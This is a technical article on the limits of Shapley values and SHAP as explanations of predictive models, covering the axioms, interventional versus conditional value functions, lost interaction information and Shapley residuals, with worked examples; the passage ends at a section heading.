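# The limits of Shapley values as explanations: lost information and the causality problem

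## What is a Shapley value, and how does a prediction become a game?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group has earned among its members. Each member receives the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, and economists have used it to study markets and production. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to predictive models by treating the model's inputs as the members and its prediction as the earnings. For a model that scores loan applications, the inputs might be income, age and existing debt. The rule gives each input a share of the prediction, and people read these shares as an explanation of the prediction.

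Researchers disagree about how much such a list explains. Their disagreement depends on details of the arithmetic, which is short enough to show in full.

### Dividing a payoff

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and v(S) is the amount it can secure by itself. The empty coalition gets nothing, so v(∅) = 0, and the full set of players, N, gets v(N). The problem is how to split v(N) among the players when some matter more than others and what a player adds depends on who is already in the coalition.

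Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrated the value with a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one player owns a right glove and two others each own a left glove, and they enter a room in random order, with all six orders equally likely. The right-glove owner completes a pair in the four orders where she doesn't come first, so her value is 2/3 of a dollar. Each left-glove owner completes a pair only when he comes second, right after her, which happens in one order out of six, so his value is 1/6 of a dollar. The three values add up to one dollar. Most of it goes to the owner of the scarce glove, but the left-glove owners still get something, whereas under pure competition, as Shapley remarked, the price of the surplus glove would be zero.

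The same procedure works for any game. When player i joins a coalition S, the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is i's contribution to S. The Shapley value is i's contribution to whoever happens to have arrived earlier, averaged over all n! orders. Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so one can collect them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

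The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of S. Those players can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member, and 1/3 when S contains both other players.

Other rules are possible, for instance paying all players in proportion to what they could earn alone. The case for Shapley's rule rests on four axioms, conditions that one might want any fair division to meet:

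- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the shares by the same constant.

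The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, because any game can be written as a sum of simple games. In each simple game, a particular group of players earns a fixed amount (possibly negative) when all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. Under the dummy axiom, players outside the group get zero. Symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the fixed amount. By linearity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simple games, so the axioms determine every share. Each player receives an equal share of the fixed amount for every group they belong to.

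The argument from uniqueness depends on every axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that if any one of symmetry, dummy or additivity (the summing half of linearity) is dropped, a different division can satisfy the remaining axioms. Uniqueness is therefore a reason to use the Shapley value only for people who want all the axioms, and someone may want them all for dividing a dollar earned with gloves but not for dividing a prediction.

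### From regressions to single predictions

Statisticians applied Shapley's rule to data well before SHAP, at first without knowing it. According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland in 1991 divided the R² of a regression (the proportion of the variation in an outcome that the predictors jointly account for) among the predictors in exactly Shapley's way. Stufken recognised the method as the Shapley value a year later. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) arrived at the same method from game theory. Its players are the predictors, and v(S) is the R² of a regression that uses only the predictors in S. Lipovetsky and Conklin wanted a remedy for multicollinearity, where predictors correlate so strongly that the regression's coefficients become unreliable and a predictor that looks useful can receive negative credit.

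Shares of R² describe how a model fits a whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied Shapley's rule to one prediction at a time. Their introductory example is a passenger on the Titanic. The prior probability of survival is 32 per cent, and a naive Bayes classifier gives this passenger 67 per cent. The rise comes from her being a woman; travelling third class lowers the probability, and being an adult lowers it slightly. The naive Bayes formula already splits into such contributions, and the paper aimed to obtain them for any classifier.

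Earlier general-purpose methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a small example to show the flaw in this. Suppose a model computes "x₁ OR x₂" and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Hiding either input changes nothing, because the other still guarantees an output of 1. Both inputs score zero, so the explanation accounts for none of the output. Hiding every combination of inputs fixes this. With both hidden, and with 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected output is 3/4. With one or both known, it is 1. Every coalition (set of known inputs) except the empty one is therefore worth 1/4, the increase over 3/4, and the Shapley value splits this equally, giving each input 1/8.

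Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because a model with d features has 2^d coalitions, which is more than a billion for thirty features. An earlier version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method also retrained the classifier for every subset of features. In 2010 they instead averaged over possible values of the hidden features, and estimated the Shapley value from random samples rather than going through all the orders.

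Most people now meet the approach as SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, the name that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it. (A forerunner of the paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had presented the work as an extension of Štrumbelj's method.) Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing ways of explaining predictions all had one form. Each represented the prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature:

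$$f(x)\approx\phi_0+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_d$$

They then showed that, once one has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, Shapley values are the only numbers of this form that meet three conditions. The sum must equal f(x) exactly. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that feature's number must not fall. This last condition, which they call consistency, replaces symmetry and linearity in Shapley's list, and the result relies on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. They also introduced Kernel SHAP, which obtains the values for all features together from a weighted linear regression and needs fewer runs of the model than sampling for similar accuracy.

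SHAP has since become a standard tool in the field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, describes such methods as among the dominant ways people deal with complex predictive models. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers by influence, placed Lundberg and Lee's paper second among those from NeurIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither source measures how many people use SHAP. The survey's judgement covers a wider family of methods, and the ranking reflects influence among researchers, which may differ from use in banks or hospitals.

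### The game behind a prediction

To explain a model f's prediction for one input x = (x₁, …, x_d), we treat the d features as players in a game. A coalition S is a set of features whose values count as known while the others count as unknown, and v(S) is the output we expect from the model when only the values in S are known.

The value v(S) is easy to choose when S contains every feature or none. With every feature known, v(N) is the prediction itself, f(x). With none known, the natural guess is the average prediction E[f(X)], where X is an input drawn at random from the data. Strictly, a game must give the empty coalition a value of zero, but subtracting E[f(X)] from every v(S) achieves this without changing any feature's contribution. By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between this prediction and the average. A feature with a negative Shapley value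 has pulled the prediction down.

The coalitions in between are harder. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs blank, so a model that takes ten features needs ten numbers even when the coalition contains only four. Something has to stand in for the other six. Two rules dominate the literature. Write x_S for the known values and S̄ for the features left out. The marginal value function is

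$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal rule draws the left-out features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. In practice, one takes many rows of the dataset, overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. The conditional rule draws the left-out features only from cases that match x on the known ones. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and the person is two metres tall. When the coalition contains only height, the marginal rule averages the model's output over the weights of the whole population, while the conditional rule averages it over the weights of people who are two metres tall.

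The vocabulary can confuse newcomers. In statistics, the "marginal" distribution of some variables is their distribution with the rest ignored. In game theory, a player's "marginal contribution" is what the player adds to a coalition, which is an unrelated use of the word. Much of the software and many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

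If the features are independent, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others, so both rules draw from the same distribution and give the same v(S) for every S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then offered independence as an assumption that makes the calculation easier. As Kumar and colleagues note in their 2020 paper, Kernel SHAP therefore computes the marginal version whether or not the features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which rule is right for correlated features, and Shapley's axioms cannot settle the dispute because they apply only after someone has chosen v.

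Shapley values are simplest for a linear model with independent features. If f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Anyone who understands regression can interpret these numbers, which partly explains their appeal.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use a model that is only slightly more complicated:

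$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+2x_2x_3$$

Let the three features be independent with mean zero, and take the input (1, 1, 1), for which the prediction is 3. Independence makes the marginal and conditional rules agree, and it allows one to replace each unknown feature by its mean of zero, even inside the product. The eight coalitions then have these values:

| Known features | Expected output | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
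| none | 0 + 2·0·0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 + 2·0·0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 + 2·1·0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 + 2·0·1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 + 2·1·0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 + 2·0·1 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0 + 2·1·1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 + 2·1·1 | 3 |

There are six orders in which the features can become known. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, for example, the game goes from 0 to 1 when x₁ joins, stays at 1 when x₂ joins and jumps to 3 when x₃ joins, so the contributions are 1, 0 and 2. All six orders together give:

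| Order of joining | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Contribution of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of each feature is 1, and the three values add up to the prediction of 3, as efficiency requires. The coalition formula gives the same answer for x₂, which adds 0 to the empty coalition and to {x₁}, and 2 to {x₃} and to {x₁, x₃}. With the weights from earlier, the sum is (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·2 = 1. The simple games in the uniqueness argument also lead to this result, because this game is the sum of two of them. In one, x₁ earns 1 alone, and in the other, x₂ and x₃ earn 2 together and split it evenly. The final row of the table does not show this structure, because it gives the same value for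 x₁, which adds 1 in every order, and x₂, which adds either 2 or 0.

### Seeing a needle fall and pushing it down

Every v(S) above is the output we should expect from the model when we know the values of the features in S. People who ask for an explanation often want to know instead what would happen if somebody changed a feature. An old example shows the difference.

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm. Suppose the pressure is low on 20 per cent of days, storms occur on 70 per cent of those days and 5 per cent of the rest, and the barometer is perfectly accurate. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 70 per cent. Someone who forces the needle down on a random day neither learns anything about the pressure nor changes it, so the probability of a storm stays at its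 overall rate of 0.2·0.7 + 0.8·0.05, or 18 per cent.

A causal graph records the facts behind this difference. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here arrows run from pressure to barometer and from pressure to storm, but there is none between barometer and storm. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value. In the example, P(storm | barometer = low) is 70 per cent, while P(storm | do(barometer = low)) is 18 per cent. On the graph, do(barometer = low) erases the arrow from pressure to barometer, since the finger now sets the needle, and leaves the arrow from pressure to storm.

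Data on barometers and storms, however plentiful, can be used to estimate the probability of a storm when the barometer reads low, but generally not the probability of a storm if someone moves the needle to a low reading. Estimating the second probability requires an experiment or knowledge of the causal graph. A forecasting model trained on such data may rely heavily on the barometer and be right to do so. The barometer will then get a large Shapley value on stormy days. Typing a lower reading into the model changes the forecast but not the weather. The marginal value function is called "interventional" because it changes the model's inputs in this way. It doesn't show whether moving the real needle would have a similar effect.

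Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction between attribution and causal effect. In their account, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and the results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which are true even less often.

Shapley values have two limits as explanations. First, a game on d features assigns a number to each of the 2^d − 1 nonempty coalitions, but there are only d Shapley values, so most of the game's information about how the features act together is lost. Second, when the values depend on correlations in the data, we cannot infer from them alone what causes what.

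## What is lost when a game is reduced to one number per feature?

The Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1 for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ do not determine the seven coalition values behind them. A game with n features has 2^n − 1 coalition values but only n Shapley values, so games can differ in 2^n − 1 − n independent ways without any effect on their Shapley values. That is 4 ways for three features, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty.

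### Games with the same Shapley values

Because the Shapley value is linear, two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference is a game in which every player's Shapley value is zero. These zero-value games form the null space of the Shapley value. *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985) breaks this space into simpler parts. *Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research that followed, lists the three kinds of game that generate it. In each kind, any coalition not mentioned is worth nothing.

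- All coalitions of one size, short of the full set, have the same value. With ten features, such games account for 9 of the 1,013 independent differences.
- The single players have values that add up to zero, and every coalition of one larger size, again short of the full set, is worth minus the sum of its members' values. These games account for 72.
- Only coalitions of one size have values, and for each player the values of the coalitions containing that player add up to zero. These games account for the other 932.

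A later description of the null space is easier to picture. For any group of two or more players, there is a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains exactly one member of the group and 0 otherwise. Béal and colleagues call this the "dog eat dog" game, because a member creates value only when no other member is present. Players outside the group add nothing, so their Shapley values are zero. The members are interchangeable and the full set of players is worth 0, so their Shapley values are zero too. With n players there are 2^n − 1 − n such games, one for each group, and Yokote proved in 2015 that every game in the null space is a sum of multiples of them.

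### Two models with one explanation

The model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ also predicts 3 at (1, 1, 1), and its Shapley values there are also 1, 1 and 1. Kumar and colleagues set it beside x₁ + 2x₂x₃ in their 2021 paper. With independent features of mean zero, the two games compare as follows:

| Known features | x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
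| x₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last column is itself a game, and it lies in the null space because every feature's Shapley value in it is 0. x₁ never changes a coalition's value, so its Shapley value is 0. When x₂ joins the empty coalition or {x₁}, the value falls by 1, and when it joins {x₃} or {x₁, x₃}, the value rises by 1. The falls have weights 1/3 and 1/6, and the rises have weights 1/6 and 1/3, so they cancel and x₂'s Shapley value is also 0. By symmetry, so is x₃'s. The column is the "dog eat dog" game for x₂ and x₃ with its sign reversed.

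Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output of the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but 2 to the output of x₁ + 2x₂x₃. Someone who has only the three Shapley values, all equal to 1, can't tell which change to expect.

A second explanation would help in this case. At (1, 2, 1), the additive model's Shapley values are 1, 2 and 1, while the other model's are 1, 2 and 2, because Shapley values always split the product term equally between x₂ and x₃. An analyst who compares explanations across many inputs can recover some of what a single explanation leaves out, but a loan applicant usually gets only one.

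### Zeros and equal shares

A feature can matter to a decision and still have a Shapley value of exactly zero. Kumar and colleagues construct an admissions rule that uses only gender g, which is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and department d, which is 1 or −1:

$$f(g,d)=g+d-2gd$$

The rule admits an applicant when f is above zero, which requires g and d to have opposite signs. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 has f = 0. If the two features are independent with mean zero, the expected output for this applicant is 1 when only gender is known and also 1 when only department is known. Gender therefore adds 1 when it joins the empty coalition and −1 when it joins {d}. These average to 0, and the same holds for department, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet a man who applied to the same department would score 2 and be admitted.

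The cancellation in this contrived example also occurs with real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour, then computed marginal Shapley values. The tree's average output is 0.24. For a light reading of 320 at ten o'clock, fixing the light alone raises the output to 0.40, fixing the hour alone raises it to 0.25, and fixing both lowers it to 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 when it is fixed first and subtracts 0.24 when it is fixed second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.04. Light changes the output substantially in either order, but a reader would naturally take such a small value to mean that it hardly matters to this prediction.

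Shapley values also hide differences between features that a model multiplies together. Suppose the features are independent and each has mean zero. A coalition that leaves out even one of them has an expected output of zero, so only the full set can have a nonzero value, and the axioms require an equal split. For x₁x₂x₃ at (10, 1, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and every feature gets 1/3, even though adding 0.1 to x₃ would double the prediction and adding 0.1 to x₁ would raise it by only 1 per cent. Kumar and colleagues gave the general result in a 2020 paper and objected that the shares stay equal however much larger one input is than another.

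The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, since the product needs all three factors equally. But it also depends heavily on the features having zero means. If each feature had a mean of 1 instead, the Shapley values for the same model at the same point would be 4.95 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −4.95 for x₃. These values reflect the inputs rather well, since x₁ is far above its average, x₂ is exactly at its average and x₃ is far below. The example is therefore a fair warning about models that multiply centred features, and many analysts centre their features before training. It doesn't show that Shapley values ignore the size of the inputs in every model that contains a product.

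### Averages over reference points and over instances

The marginal Shapley value averages over the orders in which features join and also over the values that replace the left-out features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) separates these two averages. In a single-reference game, as the paper calls it, every left-out feature takes its value from one row of the data, the reference. The Shapley values of that game divide the difference between the prediction being explained and the prediction for the reference among the features. By linearity, a feature's marginal Shapley value is the average of its single-reference values over all the references.

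Positive and negative effects can cancel here as well. Suppose a model adds one point for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. Half of the reference applicants earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000. Income adds 20 points to the applicant's score relative to the poorer half and subtracts 20 relative to the richer half, so its average effect is 0. This correctly describes how much income contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, but it would be a bad guide to whether the model uses income.

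Merrick and Taly found a case of this in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the average attribution was 3 for the hour of the day and 47 for temperature. But in more than 60 per cent of the single-reference games, the hour had the largest attribution, positive in some and negative in others. They also examined a model of personal income that gave a surprisingly low score to someone with a lot of education. Education's average attribution was −0.01. When they grouped the references by the attributions they produced, education's attribution was −0.47 relative to one group, which made up 2.1 per cent of the references.

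Their remedy is to choose the references to suit the question. To explain why a lender's model rejected an application, they compare it with accepted applications only. When they tried this, the attributions of credit score and income rose from 0.00 to 0.02 each, and that of the debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts still had the largest attribution, at 0.11.

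Many analysts then average again, over instances. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, report that researchers in the sciences commonly average the absolute Shapley values of each feature over a dataset, rank the features by the result and drop those at the bottom. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative cases from cancelling, but it loses the direction of the effect. The average also combines how often a feature affects predictions with how much, so a feature that moves one prediction in a hundred by 50 points gets the same score as one that moves every prediction by half a point.

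Taking absolute values cannot undo a cancellation that has already happened within each instance. In the admissions rule, with references from both departments, gender's Shapley value is g(1 − d), which is 0 for everyone who applies to the department with d = 1. A chart for those applicants would therefore show a bar of zero length for gender, even though the rule admits every man who applies there and rejects everyone else. With references from the same department only, gender's value would be 1 for each man and −1 for each of the other applicants.

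Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the features are independent and a feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every possible input, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature, so one can safely discard it. (In the admissions example, gender goes unnoticed only because the chart leaves out the other department.) The guarantee fails when features are correlated. They construct a model that depends on a feature whose Shapley value is zero at every point where there are data. They restore the guarantee by shuffling each column of the dataset separately before calculating the values, which makes the features independent.

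### The dispute over linearity

Since the equal splits follow from the axioms, some critics object to the axioms themselves, particularly linearity. In a 1994 textbook that Kumar and colleagues quote, Osborne and Rubinstein call the part of linearity about adding games "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. The complaint is easy to understand in economics, where it isn't obvious what it means to add two games, or why a player's share in the sum should be related to the shares in the parts.

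For predictive models, the sum often does mean something. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and linearity guarantees that the forest's Shapley values are the averages of the trees' values. Kumar and colleagues also show what happens without linearity. A rule that gives nothing to features that never contribute and splits the payoff equally among the others satisfies symmetry, dummy and efficiency. For the model 100x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with means of zero, this rule gives each feature 50.5, while the Shapley values are 100 and 1. The equal split is a poor explanation of a linear model, so wanting sensible numbers for additive models is a good reason to keep linearity.

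They then argue that, for someone who wants to know which changes to the data would change the prediction most, Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as the equal split is about linear ones. This is right for the product of centred features, but it seems too strong as a general claim, because many non-additive models have a large additive part, which the Shapley value assigns correctly.

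The Shapley value can be proved unique without assuming linearity. Young's theorem, which Lundberg and Lee relied on, uses a different condition, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) replaces additivity with the requirement that no coalition can raise its members' total payoff by shifting worth among its own subcoalitions or by lowering its own worth. This requirement is sensible for players who might collude, but features of a dataset can't collude. A new justification for the same n numbers also doesn't recover the information they leave out. A different rule with n outputs would lose information too, because any continuous rule that turns 2^n − 1 freely varying values into n numbers gives some different games the same result.

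### Which uses suffer

Every summary loses information, but people still use averages even though they leave out the spread. To divide a payoff among n players, n numbers are enough. In Shapley's glove market, for example, the traders want to know how much each of them receives.

This loss matters more in audits, because an auditor looking for discrimination usually hopes to learn something from values of zero. Merrick and Taly show that a feature the model ignores always has a marginal Shapley value of zero, so a nonzero value proves that the model uses the feature. But a value of zero for a single prediction does not prove that the model ignores the feature, as the rejected applicant's case shows.

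Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average over every possible contrast is a sensible summary in explanations meant for people. They cite research suggesting that when people explain things to one another, they select a few contrasts and prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. In one example, beetles grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. Suppose we compare a beetle that has both mutations and lives at that temperature with one that has neither and lives at a different temperature. The game is the same as the glove market, with the temperature as the right glove, so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The necessary cause gets the largest value, but an additive model with effects of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would give the same values. These values therefore don't show that the beetle could have lacked one of the mutations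 and still grown long wings, or that it couldn't have grown them without the right temperature.

Weighting coalitions differently recovers only some of the lost information. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates how much. Semivalues, which include the Shapley value, average a player's contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. All the semivalues of all the players together provide n² − n + 1 independent numbers, or 91 of the 1,023 needed to describe a game with ten features. The remaining 932 correspond to the third kind of game in Kleinberg and Weiss's description. The smallest games of this kind have four features. For (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean zero, {x₁, x₂} is worth 1 and {x₁, x₃} is worth −1, but every semivalue of every feature is 0. Recovering more requires either weights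 that treat the features unequally or numbers for groups of features, which interaction indices provide.

Counting dimensions treats all games as equally likely, but the games that arise in practice may be far from random. Fried measured what fraction of a ten-player game's squared size lies in the part that affects its semivalues. The fraction was 0.996 for runway costs shared among airlines, 0.98 for bankruptcy claims and 0.90 for weighted voting, compared with 0.089 for random games. The contrast is weaker in another natural coordinate system, where bankruptcy drops to 0.54 and random games rise to 0.64. These figures also overstate how much the Shapley value alone preserves, because they describe the whole family of semivalues together. For example, a ten-player game in which each coalition S is worth |S|² and one in which it is worth 10|S| both score 1.000, but they have the same Shapley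 values, 10 for every player.

Fried expects feature attribution to resemble the random games more than the classical ones because in attribution it matters which features combine. However, the preprint contains no measurements of trained models, and explaining a nearly additive model with one number per feature would lose very little information. The loss depends on the game behind each explanation, and Kumar and colleagues devised Shapley residuals to measure it for each feature.

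## Can the lost information be measured?

When a game is additive, its Shapley values lose no information. Each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value, so adding up the members' Shapley values gives the value of any coalition. The model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ gives a game of this kind, which game theorists call inessential. A Shapley residual measures how far a feature departs from this additive pattern in a particular game.

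### Contributions on the edges of a cube

The coalitions can be drawn as the corners of a hypercube, with an edge between any two that differ by one feature. Two features give a square, three give an ordinary cube, and n features give a hypercube with 2^n corners and n·2^(n−1) edges. Each corner is labeled with the value v(S) of its coalition S. Each edge is labeled with the change in v when a feature joins, which is that feature's contribution to the coalition. An order of joining is then a path along the edges from the empty coalition to the full one.

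The changes in value along the edges of a closed loop add up to zero, because the loop ends at the corner where it started. This usually fails if we keep only one feature's contributions and set all the other edges to zero.

The office-occupancy tree gives a numerical example of this failure. In the prediction discussed earlier, light contributes 0.16 when it joins first and −0.24 when it joins second. We keep these two differences, set the differences on the hour's two edges to zero, and add up the changes around the loop from the empty coalition to {light}, to both features, to {hour}, and back to the empty coalition. The first edge adds 0.16. The third edge removes light from the full coalition, which reverses a contribution of −0.24 and so adds 0.24. The other two edges add nothing, so the total is 0.40. In any game the changes around a loop sum to zero, so no game has these four differences.

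Least squares finds the game that comes closest, in the sense that its edge differences have the smallest total squared distance from the four numbers. Surveyors have a similar problem when the heights they measure around a circuit don't close. On a square, the solution is to spread the error of 0.40 equally over the four edges:

| Edge | Light's contribution | Closest fit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
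| none → light | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| hour → both | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| none → hour | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| light → both | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The fitted game's value is 0.06 at {light} and 0.10 at {hour}. At the full coalition it is −0.04, which is light's Shapley value. The last column is light's Shapley residual, and its norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) is 0.20, five times the size of the Shapley value.

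For any game, let ∇v be the list of differences on all the edges, and let ∇ᵢv be the same list with zeros everywhere except on feature i's edges. The fitted game vᵢ and the residual rᵢ are

$$v_i=\arg\min_{u(\emptyset)=0}\|\nabla u-\nabla_i v\|^2,\qquad r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i$$

Stern and Tettenhorst (2017) introduced the fitted games, which they call component games, in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*. They prove that the players' component games add up to v, that a player who never adds anything has a component game of zero, that interchangeable players have matching component games, and that the construction is linear. The values at the full coalition therefore satisfy Shapley's four axioms. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, so vᵢ(N) is player i's Shapley value. Stern and Tettenhorst wanted a new characterisation of the Shapley value, and Kumar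 and colleagues turned the remainder of the fit into a diagnostic.

Light has a fitted value of 0.10 at {hour}, even though that coalition doesn't contain it. Lim (2021), in *A Hodge Theoretic Extension of Shapley Axioms*, gives one explanation for such values. Suppose that players join and leave at random, one at a time, starting from the empty coalition, and that a player who leaves takes back what they would have added by joining. Then vᵢ(S) is the total that player i is expected to have added by the first time the coalition is exactly S. In the office tree, this comes to 0.10 for light at {hour}. Lim regards vᵢ(S) as a fair share of v(S), which might make sense for partners who come and go. There seems to be less reason to credit light with part of a prediction made from the hour alone, so in explanations the component games are mostly useful for calculating the residual.

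### Reading the size of a residual

With two features and v(∅) = 0, everything depends on one number:

$$d=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$$

The difference d is how much more a feature contributes when it joins second than when it joins first. The loop fails to close by |d|, and this error is split equally among its four edges, so each feature's residual has norm |d|/2. This norm is also the distance between each of a feature's two contributions and its Shapley value. In the office example, d is −0.40, so depending on the order, light contributes −0.04 plus or minus 0.20 and the hour contributes −0.19 plus or minus 0.20. For the admissions rule, d is −2, so gender and department have residuals of norm 1, although their Shapley values are 0.

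With any number of features, rᵢ is zero exactly when feature i adds the same amount to every coalition. If the residual is zero, the edge values around any square of the hypercube whose sides belong to i and another feature j sum to zero, with signs set by the direction of travel. Since j's edges have value zero, i's two edges must have the same value, and neighbouring squares extend this equality to all of i's edges. The game is additive exactly when every feature's residual is zero.

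The residual of a set S of features is the sum of its members' residuals. It is zero exactly when

$$v(C)=v(C\cap S)+v(C\setminus S)\quad\text{for every coalition } C$$

so members of S may interact with one another but not with anything outside S. (The definition printed by Kumar and colleagues requires this only of coalitions that contain the whole of S, which is too weak. A three-player game in which only {1, 3} is worth anything would pass for S = {1, 2}, although players 1 and 3 clearly interact.)

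For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the residual of x₁ is zero and the residuals of x₂ and x₃ each have norm √2. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃, all three residuals are zero. Residuals therefore distinguish two models that have identical Shapley values at this point. Kumar and colleagues add that the set {x₂, x₃} has a residual of zero in the first model, which shows that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other. This already follows from the zero for x₁, because the component games add up to v. The residuals of all the features therefore add up to zero, and the residual of a set is always minus the residual of the features outside it. With four or more features, the residuals of sets can provide information that the residuals of individual features don't. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, for example, each individual feature can have a nonzero residual while the residual of {x₁, x₂} is zero.

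The norm of √2 also depends on the number of features. The interaction between x₂ and x₃ has d = 2, so with only those two features the norm would be 1. Adding x₁ turns one square into two and multiplies the norm by √2, even though x₁ interacts with nothing. Ten more features that the model ignored would multiply the norm by a further 32 without changing any Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by dividing the norm of the residual by the norm of ∇v, the list of all contributions. On that scale, light scores 0.41 in the office example, close to the two-feature maximum of 0.5, which the admissions rule reaches.

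Counting every edge equally in the least-squares fit is a more basic convention. Stern and Tettenhorst show that weights depending only on coalition size give the same Shapley values but different component games. In the glove market, the component game for the player with the scarce glove assigns that player alone 5/12 if all edges count equally and 16/31 if the weights grow with coalition size. It assigns the full coalition 2/3 in both cases. The choice of weights changes the size of nonzero residuals but can't make a zero residual nonzero.

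Weighting every edge equally also fits rather badly with the Shapley value, which gives every coalition size the same total weight. With 20 features, 83 per cent of a feature's edges start from coalitions of 7 to 12 members, but those sizes supply only 30 per cent of the weight in its Shapley value. A feature could therefore have a large residual because its contribution varies erratically among mid-sized coalitions, even if its contribution is consistent across the coalitions that supply most of the weight in its Shapley value.

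### Interaction in the model or dependence in the data

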